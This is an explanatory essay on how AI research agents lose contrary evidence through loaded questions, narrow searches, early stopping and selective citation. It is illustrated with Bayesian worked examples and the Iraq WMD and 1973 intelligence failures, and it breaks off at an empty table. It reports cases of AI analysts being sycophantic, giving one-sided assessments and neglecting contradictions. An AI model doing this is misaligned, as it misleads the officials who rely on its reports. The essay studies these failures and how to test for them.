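# Selective evidence retrieval by AI analysts and the loss of disconfirming indicators

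## How an AI analyst gathers evidence and what it can lose

Selective evidence retrieval is the gathering of evidence in a way that favors one side of a question. People have always done this, and AI analysts can do it too. An AI analyst is a language model that searches a document collection and writes an assessment from what it finds. It may find sixty documents, read twenty and cite eight, and the reader sees only those eight. If most of the omitted documents counted against the conclusion, the assessment as a whole can be wrong even if every sentence in it is true.

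Intelligence agencies knew about this problem long before language models existed, and the most painful example was the American assessment of Iraq's weapons in 2002. According to *Intelligence After Next*, from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, AI tools help analysts find evidence that supports a hypothesis but do little to help them find evidence that contradicts it. Its examples are image classifiers and document sorters. It takes experiments to find out whether the same is true of systems that plan their own searches.

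Suppose an intelligence office holds a file of 400 documents on a chemical plant, plant K. The file contains purchase orders, shipping records, inspection reports, intercepted emails and trade press cuttings, most of which have no bearing on weapons. Someone in the office asks the AI analyst, "Why is plant K producing nerve-agent precursors?" Precursors are the ingredients of a nerve agent, but several are also used in pesticides, so a plant that buys or stores them may be an ordinary one. Nobody has established whether plant K is. The question therefore has a presupposition, something it takes for granted, which is that plant K is producing nerve-agent precursors. "Is plant K producing nerve-agent precursors?" does not have that presupposition.

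### From the question to the report

In the simplest design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step supplies documents to a language model, which answers from them. Newer systems are agents that choose their own searches and repeat a loop that *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. A session may involve a single retrieval or, according to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), tens to hundreds of them. Unlike a one-pass system, an agent can make up for a poor first search. But it chooses each new query in light of earlier results, so later searches can also reinforce an early lean toward one conclusion.

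Evidence can drop out before any search begins. An agent usually breaks a broad question into smaller ones. For plant K, it might ask who ordered the production, when it started and who takes the product. None of these questions allows for the answer that the plant makes only pesticide ingredients. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot asked "How did hidden organization Y secretly orchestrate event Z?" will tend to accept the premise and build a story on it, perhaps leaving out the counterarguments, unless its designers have told it to challenge questionable premises. Du reasons from how the models work and reports no experiments.

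The AI analyst then writes its search queries. A natural one is "Plant K nerve agent precursor." An inspection report that describes a pesticide line in good order shares almost no words with that query, so the search may miss it.

The search tool returns a ranked list for each query. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that can search, fetch a page or stop. In this model, each search returns a fixed number of results, each with a title, an address and a short snippet. If the list holds ten results and the inspection report ranks eleventh, the agent will not see the report in the results for that query. A document that appears on the list has *surfaced*.

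The agent fetches only some of the documents that a search surfaces, often choosing by the snippet alone, and a snippet may show the inspectors' address but omit their finding. Documents that the agent reads in full count as *opened*. Yu and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors in agents' step-by-step records. In GPT-5-mini's records from one set of 100 hard web-search tasks, the classifier found 41 cases of ineffective queries and 20 of relying on snippets without opening the page.

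*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes one set of instructions for the model to stop searching and answer only when it is confident that it has collected all necessary information. What counts as necessary depends on the question. For a question that begins with "why", three documents that suggest a motive may seem like enough. Some systems often stop too early, while others rarely do. On another of the task sets, Yu and colleagues found early stopping in 75 of 100 records for GPT-5-mini and in one of 100 for another model, MiroThinker.

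An analyst can also lose evidence when weighing the opened documents, by reading one and then discounting it. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick described from inside the CIA how human analysts do this. Before the Cuban missile crisis, refugees reported objects near Havana that looked like medium-range missiles. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish found the refugees hard to believe, so their reports could not change the analyst's mind. Yu and colleagues examined records from two report-writing agents and found neglect of contradictions or over-reliance on one source in 10 of 100 cases for one agent and 23 of 100 for the other. The tasks were general research requests with no planted hypothesis, so the figures don't measure the effect of a loaded question.

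In the last step, the agent writes the report. The documents it names there are *cited*, and a document it opened can easily go uncited. In some designs, the agent has to search its own notes as it writes. The agent that comes with *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research inside companies, stores what it reads in a database and queries that database when it writes the report. A contrary finding can be found and stored but still be left out because it doesn't match the query for the paragraph where it belongs.

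An AI analyst can fail to surface, open or cite a document. Each failure needs a different fix, and only a search log can show which one occurred. The log is the stored record of every query, result list, opened document and citation behind a report. Without it, a reader who notices that the plant K report omits the inspection cannot tell whether the analyst never found it, found it but didn't open it, or read it and left it out.

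### What the missing documents do to the conclusion

The more a document helps distinguish between the hypotheses, the more its loss matters. Suppose inspectors sampled the waste water at plant K and found only pesticide residues. This result might occur 20% of the time if the plant makes precursors, through luck or concealment, and perhaps 60% of the time if it makes only pesticide ingredients. The result is a disconfirming indicator for the precursor hypothesis because it is less likely if that hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. A document that reports a disconfirming indicator is a contrary document. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, here 20/60, or 1/3.

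Diagnosticity is how far that ratio is from 1. A guarded fence around plant K has almost none, since pesticide makers also guard their sites. Someone who already suspects the plant may find the fence sinister, but a report can include a page of such details without helping to distinguish between the hypotheses. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Heuer advises removing evidence with no diagnostic value from the comparison.

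Bayes' theorem then combines the evidence. Zlotnick writes it as R = PL, where R is the revised odds, P is the prior odds, and L is the likelihood ratio. If a troop deployment is twice as likely before a war as in peacetime, observing one doubles the odds of war. With several independent items, the analyst multiplies their likelihood ratios.

Suppose plant K has even prior odds (1 to 1) and, for now, that only five documents in the file bear on the question. Three are supporting, for example a large order for a dual-use chemical, a shipment to an odd address and an email about secrecy, and each has a likelihood ratio of 2. The other two are contrary, each with a ratio of 1/3.

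With all five documents, the odds are 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 8/9, a probability of 8/17, or about 47%.

With the contrary documents missing: 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which is a probability of 8/9, or 89%.

The probability has risen from about even to a level an official might act on. The same happens if the AI analyst opens both contrary documents and explains them away. If it attributes the clean samples to concealment, so that they seem just as likely from a guilty plant as from an innocent one, their likelihood ratio rises from 1/3 to 1. Explaining away one document this way gives a probability of 73%, and explaining away both gives 89% again.

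Multiplying the ratios assumes that the items are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. If we knew what plant K makes, for example, learning about the chemical order would tell us nothing more about whether the email exists. Items in a file often aren't independent. If all three supporting documents go back to one customs officer, they amount to roughly one item, and the full calculation gives odds of 2 × 1/9, or a probability of 18%. Leaving out the contrary documents gives 67%. Zlotnick describes a subtler failure, in which a large country threatens a small one for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then the threats have ruled out every peaceful reading except heavy pressure short of invasion, which predicts troop movements about as well as invasion does. The troop movements therefore have a ratio near 1 when they are reported, even though they look damning in hindsight.

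A reader who knows how the report's evidence was selected need not accept the 89%. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers an arguer whose job is to sell a box that may hold a diamond, and who tells no lies but chooses which signs to mention. In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky points out that each favourable sign raises the listener's estimate a little, since there might have been none, and that the estimate drops sharply when the arguer stops, since there might have been more. The rule of thumb in Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* is to ask whether one-sided evidence is stronger or weaker than expected.

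For plant K, the expectation can be expressed in numbers, with each relevant document having an 80% chance of being a supporting one if the plant makes precursors and a 40% chance if it does not. These chances match the likelihood ratios of 2 for a supporting document and 1/3 for a contrary one. Consider a report that cites three supporting documents and no contrary ones, from an AI analyst that the reader knows never cites contrary documents. The probability that plant K makes precursors then depends on how many relevant documents the file holds, and on whether the analyst cited every supporting document or stopped after finding three.

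| Relevant documents in the file | Report cites every supporting document | Report stops at three supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 89% |
| 5 | 47% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 55% |

If there are five relevant documents and the report lists all three that support guilt, the reader can infer that the other two were contrary and return to a 47% probability of guilt without seeing them. If there are ten, a guilty plant should have produced about eight supporting documents, so a full list of only three is strong evidence of innocence. In the right-hand column, the analyst stops after finding three supporting documents. A file of ten would contain at least three almost always if the plant is guilty and 83% of the time if it is innocent, so the report is very weak evidence either way. To draw any of these inferences, the reader must know the selection rule and the number of relevant documents,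 and few reports include either.

### Confirmation bias and three things that resemble it

Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or weighing evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis already held or supplied, and not every one-sided report is a case of it. Stafford, in *Confirmation bias in search*, prefers to use the term only for the seeking and calls the dismissal of unwelcome evidence "biased assimilation". The wider sense is more common, but the distinction helps anyone reading a search log, because the queries show only how evidence was sought.

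Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. It depends on the user appearing to hold an opinion and can occur without any documents. A sycophantic model might search plant K's file fairly, interpret it correctly and still write what the office wants to hear. Confirmation bias can occur without a user's opinion, because the model may cling to a hypothesis it formed itself after the first three documents.

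Ordinary relevance ranking can produce a one-sided result list even when no part of the system holds a belief. In Stafford's example, a search for "health benefits of coriander", an old-fashioned engine ranks pages containing the words "health benefits" higher because they overlap more with the query. Stafford also tried a pair of questions on Google. "Is Sheffield an unsafe city?" returned a ranking of Sheffield as the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, although it is the only major city there. "Is Sheffield a safe city?" returned the answer that it is among the safest major cities in the UK. But other people who tried the same pair did not get different answers, and Stafford wondered whether stopping at one good example had itself been confirmation bias. The effects of ranking and belief are hard to separate even in the laboratory. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped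 LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) planted wrong hypotheses in users' questions. They note that the effects fit confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy equally well, and that a query which repeats the user's words also retrieves matching documents through plain keyword ranking.

The positive test strategy is the resemblance that needs the most careful treatment, because the strategy is often the right one. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, define it as checking cases where one expects to find the property in question or already knows it is present. Psychologists had treated this habit as a failure to seek disconfirmation. Klayman and Ha reply that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean examining cases that the hypothesis predicts will lack the property or examining the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, which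 are often different.

Take a rule for spotting which of 1,000 chemical plants make precursors (the numbers are invented). Fifty plants really do. The rule also picks out fifty, and gets thirty of them right. So it wrongly accuses twenty plants and misses twenty. An inspector who visits plants on the list, which is a positive test, finds an error in 20 visits out of 50, or 40%. An inspector who visits the plants that the rule cleared finds one in 20 out of 950, about 2%. The positive test is nineteen times as likely to catch the rule in a mistake. In general, if a share p of all cases has the property and the hypothesis picks out about the same share, then

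chance of an error among the accused = chance of an error among the cleared × (1 − p)/p.

Positive tests are the better way to find errors whenever p is below one half. Klayman and Ha argue that most hypotheses people test concern minority phenomena and are roughly the right size. They also show that the result holds when the evidence is noisy, provided the noise affects both kinds of test about equally.

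The argument fails when its conditions are not met. If the hypothesis is narrower than the truth, positive tests never expose the mistake. An official who believes that only state-owned plants make precursors, when private ones do as well, can spend years inspecting state-owned plants that do make them without learning of the mistake. People make the same kind of error in Wason's rule-discovery task, a well-known experiment with number sequences. If the property is common, the errors are more likely to be among the cases that the hypothesis ruled out. The harm done by each kind of error also matters. Someone screening for a dangerous infection should worry most about the people who tested negative, since a missed case does more harm than a false alarm.

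The failure closest to the plant K case is asking questions whose answers don't help distinguish between the hypotheses. In experiments that Klayman and Ha review, people who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert liked to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party, which introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way. Klayman and Ha attribute the error to mistaking an undiagnostic question for a diagnostic one, since asking a suspected introvert "Are you shy?" is also a positive test and a reasonably good one. Searching plant K's file for purchases of dual-use chemicals has the same flaw as the party question, because a pesticide plant buys them too. Searching for the results of waste-water sampling could produce evidence for or against the hypothesis.

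Document search adds a difficulty that Klayman and Ha did not have to consider. In their analysis, a positive test always gives an answer, which may be no. An inspector who visits an accused plant, for example, sees what is there. A query for "precursor production at plant K" returns the documents that match it best. Documents that are evidence against production may describe pesticide sales without mentioning precursors, and so rank too low to be retrieved. In that case, the AI analyst has run a sensible test but received only the evidence that supports the hypothesis.

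## Contrary evidence before the Iraq war and in other intelligence failures

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991. The group found no stocks of biological weapons and no substantial stocks of chemical ones.

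Several official inquiries examined secret records to find out what had gone wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the estimate with the reporting it was based on. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, covered Iraq in the *Case Study* chapter of its 2005 report. In Britain, the Butler Review (2004) examined the intelligence, and the Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot (2016) examined the whole decision to go to war.

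Together, these accounts describe evidence that the agencies never collected, that one office failed to pass to another, that analysts discounted, and that writers left out of the summary. The corresponding failures for an AI analyst are not running a search, not surfacing or opening a document, explaining away a document it has read, and not citing one it has read.

The hypothesis was reasonable because Iraq had used chemical weapons, lied to UN inspectors, and hidden a nuclear programme so well that its true size astonished the agencies after the 1991 Gulf War. When the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies lost their best source of information. According to the WMD Commission, analysts then came to treat the hypothesis as a presumption and began to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

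The presumption also shaped what people looked for. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the officers who recruit and question human sources received no guidance to establish whether Iraq had such weapons. Their guidance presupposed the weapons and covered the extent of production and the location of hidden stocks, much as the question about plant K presupposes precursor production. Even the request for the estimate presupposed weapons programs. Senator Bob Graham asked for a paper "on the status of Iraq's programs to develop weapons of mass destruction".

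The drafters had less than three weeks, though the officers responsible would have liked about three months. They built the text from existing papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official told the committee that such experts would only have been "an amen chorus".

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. UN resolutions barred the purchase because such tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. They can also serve as the bodies of small artillery rockets. The CIA wrote in April 2001 that the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment. The next day the Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, judged that some other use was more likely. Within a month it had identified one, the 81-millimetre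 rockets that Iraq made at its Nasser plant from tubes it had declared to inspectors in 1996.

The Senate Intelligence Committee published the measurements side by side. Beams and Zippe, in the last two columns, are early centrifuge designs named after the engineers who developed them.

| | Tubes Iraq sought | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Beams rotor | Zippe rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | about 900 mm | 332 mm |
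| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 69.85 mm | 74.2 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 3.175 mm | 1 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | duralumin | 2000-series aluminium |

The estimate contained a similar table, but with no column for the rocket tubes. It also gave the wall thickness of the Zippe centrifuge as 2.8 mm, although Department of Energy analysts had repeatedly pointed out the mistake and had checked the figure with Zippe himself. Readers who relied on the table could see that the tubes roughly matched two centrifuges, but not that they exactly matched a rocket.

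Every agency agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into centrifuge rotors, and many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) treated this agreement as evidence that Iraq intended to. But the tubes could be made into rotors whatever Iraq wanted them for, so their suitability does not help show whether they were meant for centrifuges or rockets. The match between the tubes' dimensions and the rocket's helps a great deal, because it would be expected if Iraq was making rockets and a strange coincidence if it was making centrifuges, unless Iraq had chosen the dimensions as a disguise. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) would have required the analysts to assess each fact against both hypotheses.

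The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, called Iraq's explanation that its aluminium tubes were for rockets "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA told senior officials much the same. The WMD Commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become impossible to disprove for some in the intelligence community, because they treated evidence on either side as support for it. After the war, the former head of Iraq's enrichment programme said that rockets would have made a poor cover story because Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind.

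Some of the evidence never reached the people who needed it. The Army center judged the tubes' walls too thick for rockets, although Iraq's existing rockets had walls of exactly the same thickness. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. The Department of Energy had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they had not received its papers. The CIA then treated the center's opinion as expert support for its own. The CIA also produced at least nine more papers on the tubes between July 2001 and July 2002, but most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not respond to them.

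Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and a CIA officer proposed getting the Medusa's specifications. The WMD Commission reports that the CIA turned the request down in early September 2002 because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. The CIA's centrifuge analyst gave the Senate Intelligence Committee a somewhat different account, saying he had twice asked a foreign government about the Medusa and received nothing. In both accounts, the CIA settled its view without data that would have shown that the Medusa's tubes had the same alloy and dimensions as Iraq's.

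The CIA also commissioned tests to see whether the tubes could spin fast enough, and did not invite the Department of Energy. The centrifuge analyst explained that the CIA was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The first report on the later tests, in January 2003, described five spins, one of which succeeded at 90,000 revolutions per minute. A correction in May, after the invasion, disclosed that there had been 31 spins. Only one sample had reached 90,000 without visible deformation, and it had run for 65 minutes, while a working centrifuge has to maintain that speed for years.

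Iraq's request for tighter manufacturing tolerances than rockets normally need gave the centrifuge theory some support. Even the Iraq Survey Group found this hard to reconcile with the cruder tubes that Iraq's rocket builders were accepting in the months before the war. The Department of Energy argued that inexperienced engineers tend to over-specify designs they copy, and that the tolerances were looser than those Iraq had once used for centrifuges. The tolerances are hard to call decisive in either direction, and the tubes' exact match with the rocket was much stronger evidence.

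The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau both rejected the centrifuge theory, and the estimate gave each a text box to explain why. But the main text attributed the theory to "most agencies", a majority that included the agencies for intercepted communications and satellite imagery, whose specialities have little to do with centrifuges. The Department of Energy also weakened its own objection by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It based this on other signs, such as attempts to buy magnets and reports of a uranium deal with Niger that later turned out to rest on forged documents. That left the State Department alone in dissent on the main question. An Energy analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

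Later accounts gave the dissent even less space. The CIA's public white paper of October 2002 named neither department and said only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons. The CIA's December paper, *U.S. Analysis of Iraq's Declaration*, faulted Iraq for failing to explain the tubes and left out both departments' views. A State Department analyst complained by email, but according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the talking points that followed on 30 December omitted those views again. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* adds that administration officials played down the dissents in public.

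British analysts had noted that Iraq would have to re-engineer the tubes substantially before they could work in a centrifuge. The Butler Review found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 omitted this, which made the nuclear explanation look stronger than the analysts thought it was.

### Curveball

Most of what the agencies believed about Iraq's biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He said that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological agents to evade inspectors. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and gave the results to Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon's human intelligence service. Defense HUMINT circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

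Defense HUMINT did not try to vet him. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts were responsible for deciding whether he was credible. Analysts could judge whether the factories he described would work, and thought they would, but they had no way to find out whether he had been where he said. Nobody had collected the missing evidence, though some of it was within reach. After the war, investigators interviewed his former supervisors and learned that his office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed its secret programme had begun.

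There were warnings about Curveball. The foreign intelligence service had refused a meeting with him, partly on the grounds that he spoke no English. An American officer who met him in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well and appeared to have a hangover. By early 2001 the service was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. The CIA's biological weapons analysts knew of these concerns but still trusted him. Analysts at other agencies did not receive the messages about his handling.

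The most telling contrary evidence came from satellite images, which showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile factories took in and out of one site. Analysts set the images aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. When CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in person, in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

The evidence that seemed to support Curveball was weaker than it looked. Satellite images confirmed that buildings stood where he said they did, but as one CIA officer argued at the time, this proved only that he had been there. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and three other people had supplied one each, though the estimate attributed its judgement to "multiple sensitive sources". His 100 reports amounted to roughly one item of evidence, because if he was lying, all of them were worthless. The same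 is true of the plant K documents that go back to a single customs officer.

One of the other three was already known to be a fabricator. Defense HUMINT had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had neither withdrawn his report nor attached the warning to it. To know the report was suspect, an analyst had to remember the warning and recognise the source. By July his report was back in use, and it went into the estimate.

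The most serious doubts about Curveball came up at a lunch around the time of the estimate, when a CIA division chief asked the foreign intelligence service's representative for access to him. By the division chief's account, the representative said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny having said so. The division chief says he told three offices but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other sources. He did not know how much depended on Curveball, and the analysts who did know trusted him.

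On 19 December 2002, one of the division chief's officers argued with the CIA's biological weapons analyst about whether to believe Curveball, and the analyst prevailed. The memorandum that followed gave the reasons for believing Curveball and played down the objections. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's story to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief says he warned the CIA's director and deputy director in the days before, but both deny it. The WMD Commission could not fully reconcile their accounts. It found that the criticism became milder as officials wrote it down and passed it up the hierarchy, and it found no evidence that the criticism ever reached Powell.

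### Denials and empty searches

Some sources who might have known said that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that analysts and collectors assumed these sources were lying or ignorant, but valued sources who reported that Iraq had such weapons. A former manager of the CIA's Iraq task force later said that the agency had tended to dismiss denials as the Iraqi party line.

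Other denials do not seem to have reached policymakers. In July 2004 James Risen reported in *The New York Times* that the CIA had contacted relatives of Iraqi weapons scientists before the war, that the relatives had said the programmes had been abandoned, and that the CIA had not told the president. These statements would not have settled the matter, since a scientist might deceive a relative or ask one to lie, but policymakers need to know about such reports to give them even a little weight.

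When satellites failed to find the mobile factories at a site that a source had named, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding them. In a memorandum to a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM", the UN inspection body of the 1990s, "indicate they are well hidden".

A search that finds nothing cannot be evidence for hidden weapons. Leaving false alarms aside, a search will always find nothing if there are no weapons, but if there are weapons, it will find nothing only when it misses them. The likelihood ratio for weapons is therefore the chance that a search misses real weapons, which is at most 1. If searches miss well-hidden weapons 80% of the time, one empty search has a ratio of 0.8 and barely changes the odds. Ten independent empty searches have a combined ratio of 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and cut the odds roughly ninefold. But the searches may not be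 independent, because one good hiding method could defeat all ten, in which case they provide little more evidence than one. Iraq's record of concealment was a sound reason to put the ratio close to 1, but it could not justify a ratio above 1.

UN inspectors returned in November 2002, which gave intelligence agencies a chance to test their beliefs. The estimate had named a vaccine institute at Amiriyah as a site for making biological agents, but the inspectors found no sign of such work there. Analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience in the face of Iraqi deception. At the Nasser plant, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes. Many of the remaining tubes had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq wanted new ones with a protective coating. The inspectors also found records accounting for the tight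 tolerances. The CIA rejected the IAEA's conclusions and suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. The Butler Review expressed surprise that neither officials nor intelligence staff in Britain had re-examined their intelligence in early 2003, as the negative results accumulated.

Contrary evidence was still hard to obtain after the invasion. In June 2003 the agencies gave the Senate Intelligence Committee nineteen volumes of assessments and the reporting behind them. That October the committee's staff asked specifically for any further intelligence that contradicted the assessments. The agencies replied that they were working on the request and had meanwhile found six more volumes of material supporting the assessments. They delivered the contrary material in late November.

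### Layering

Even a careful reader of the 2002 estimate could not have seen how little evidence supported some of its judgements. The Senate Intelligence Committee attributes this partly to "layering", which means building an assessment mainly on earlier ones, with little new reporting. The committee considers layering legitimate as long as each new assessment carries over the uncertainty of the earlier ones. American analytic standards now require writers to explain such uncertainties, which the estimate's drafters often did not do.

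In its clearest example, analysts regarded the presence of a certain type of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between sites in spring 2002. That judgment was in turn the main basis for the estimate's conclusion that Iraq had resumed production and held up to 500 metric tons of chemical agent, much of it made within the past year. The conclusion omitted the uncertainty expressed in the two earlier judgments.

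Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance that the truck was there for weapons work, a 70% chance that Iraq was moving weapons if it was, and a 70% chance that Iraq had resumed production if it was moving weapons. Each step looks fairly safe, but the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. There is a 51% chance that at least one of the first two steps is wrong. If Iraq still had a 20% chance of having resumed production in that case, the total chance is 0.343 + 0.51 × 0.2, or about 45%. A writer who takes each step as settled will report 70%, or something close to certainty if the last "probably" is dropped too.

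Layering also makes contrary evidence easy to miss when it arrives late. Evidence that the truck was carrying water bears on the 500-ton figure, but only a reader who knows that the figure depends on the truck will see the connection. The WMD Commission noted in 2005 that the agencies still had no electronic means of tracing which finished papers had relied on which sources. When a source was discredited, nobody could be sure of finding every judgement that had to be withdrawn.

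### The dispute over causes

Both American inquiries looked for political pressure on analysts and reported finding none. The WMD Commission stated that analysts "universally asserted" that pressure had never made them alter a judgement, and it blamed thin intelligence and poor analysis. But the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the assessments, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

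Outside critics were less sure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. After the commission reported, Carnegie's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) held that it was still impossible to say whether the White House had pushed too hard. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* pointed to technical incompetence, including simple numerical mistakes about the tubes.

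The dates suggest that political pressure did not cause the two central errors. The CIA concluded in April 2001, well before the push for war, that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts were already raising their estimates of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, under President Clinton, because of Curveball's reports. Pressure could still have made analysts more certain in 2002 or slower to reconsider.

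Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the inquiries had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had directly pressured them. He said this would catch only the crudest interference, which analysts are unlikely to admit to anyway. In his view, policymakers influenced the work mainly by choosing the questions. He compared intelligence to a field of rocks, too many for anyone to turn over. If officials keep asking about the same few rocks, the agencies produce report after report on what lies under them, and the quantity makes the problem look bigger than it is.

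Pillar's main example was the supposed link between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda, which the administration repeatedly asked about. His argument applies less well to the claims about Iraq's weapons. He accepted that the Clinton administration and most Western governments had also believed Iraq had them, and senators, several of them sceptical of the war, requested the 2002 estimate. He was also defending a profession that had taken most of the blame. Still, the instructions to collectors support his main point. Officers ordered to find the hidden stocks were poorly placed to discover that there were none, even without pressure from anyone. The Iraq Inquiry found the same omission in Britain, where neither the intelligence committee nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons.

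In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), the political scientist Robert Jervis disputed the official reports' assumption that better methods would have produced the right answer. Saddam had obstructed inspectors for years and put up with ruinous sanctions. The obvious explanation was that he had something to hide, and at the time this seemed more plausible than the truth. Jervis thought it sensible for analysts to judge a new report partly by how well it fitted what they already knew. Their error was to overlook that their confidence came much more from that general picture than from the reports. He argued that better work would have made them less certain, but that most would probably still have believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

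The dissenters' record supports him. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes and still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's bureau was the most sceptical of the agencies, but it wrote that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. Its dissent was only that the evidence for a full programme was inadequate. Better methods would still have reversed the conclusions on individual items. The WMD Commission held that an even-handed look at the tubes should have led analysts to conclude they were for rockets, and that a proper check on Curveball might have removed nearly all the support for the claim about mobile factories. Since the agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme, reversing that conclusion would have left the nuclear judgement with little support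 beyond Iraq's history.

### The October 1973 war

Israel's military intelligence made the opposite mistake in 1973, when it failed to predict a real attack. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this "the Concept". It was based on good information about Egyptian thinking, but President Anwar Sadat had since changed his mind.

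Evidence against the Concept was lost in ways similar to those the Iraq inquiries later described. In early October 1973, Israeli military intelligence took the massing of Egyptian forces along the Suez Canal for an annual exercise. A junior officer in Southern Command, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise was a cover for an attack. His superior did not send them on, and headquarters learned of them only after the war. According to the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, the head of military intelligence declined to switch on special listening devices in Egypt, while other leaders believed they were running and took the silence as reassuring. When Soviet advisers' families began hurriedly leaving Egypt and Syria, analysts admitted they could not explain it but still rated war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

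Analysts in both countries were also trying not to repeat an earlier mistake. The Americans had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and were determined not to do so again. Israel had responded to an alarm in the spring of 1973 with costly preparations for a war that did not come. Its military intelligence had doubted the alarm and became more confident in the Concept afterwards.

Israel had plenty of good evidence of an attack and misread it, whereas the Americans had very little direct evidence about Iraq after 1998, so a handful of contrary items made up a large share of what they knew. The cases also differ politically, because Israel's leaders were not trying to build a case for the conclusion their analysts reached. A fixed premise was enough to make the Israeli analysts explain away the warnings, which makes it easier to believe that the American analysts could have gone wrong in the same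 way without anyone pressuring them.

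## Testing whether the answer depends on how the question is put

To test whether an AI analyst's report depends on what the question assumes, the operator changes the assumption, keeps everything else the same and compares the reports. Presupposition sensitivity is how much the conclusion or the evidence changes. The test may take an afternoon. Nobody could run it on the American intelligence agencies in 2002 by asking them about Iraq again, without assuming it had weapons, to see whether they would reach the same estimate.

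The operator can run this test without knowing what plant K makes, because the file supports the same conclusion however the office words its question. The wording could itself be evidence, since a colleague who asks why plant K is producing precursors may know something that is not in the file, and a human analyst would sensibly give that a little weight. But the office asked for an assessment of the file, and if the assessment includes the office's own belief, the office will count that belief twice.

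### Writing the versions

The first step is to list what the question presupposes, which is whatever all its direct answers take for granted. Small words can add to the list. In "When did plant K resume production?", the word "resume" adds the presupposition that the plant had stopped. Presuppositions are best varied one at a time, because otherwise nobody can tell which one changed the answer.

For plant K, the three versions might read as follows.

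| Version | Question |
|---|---|
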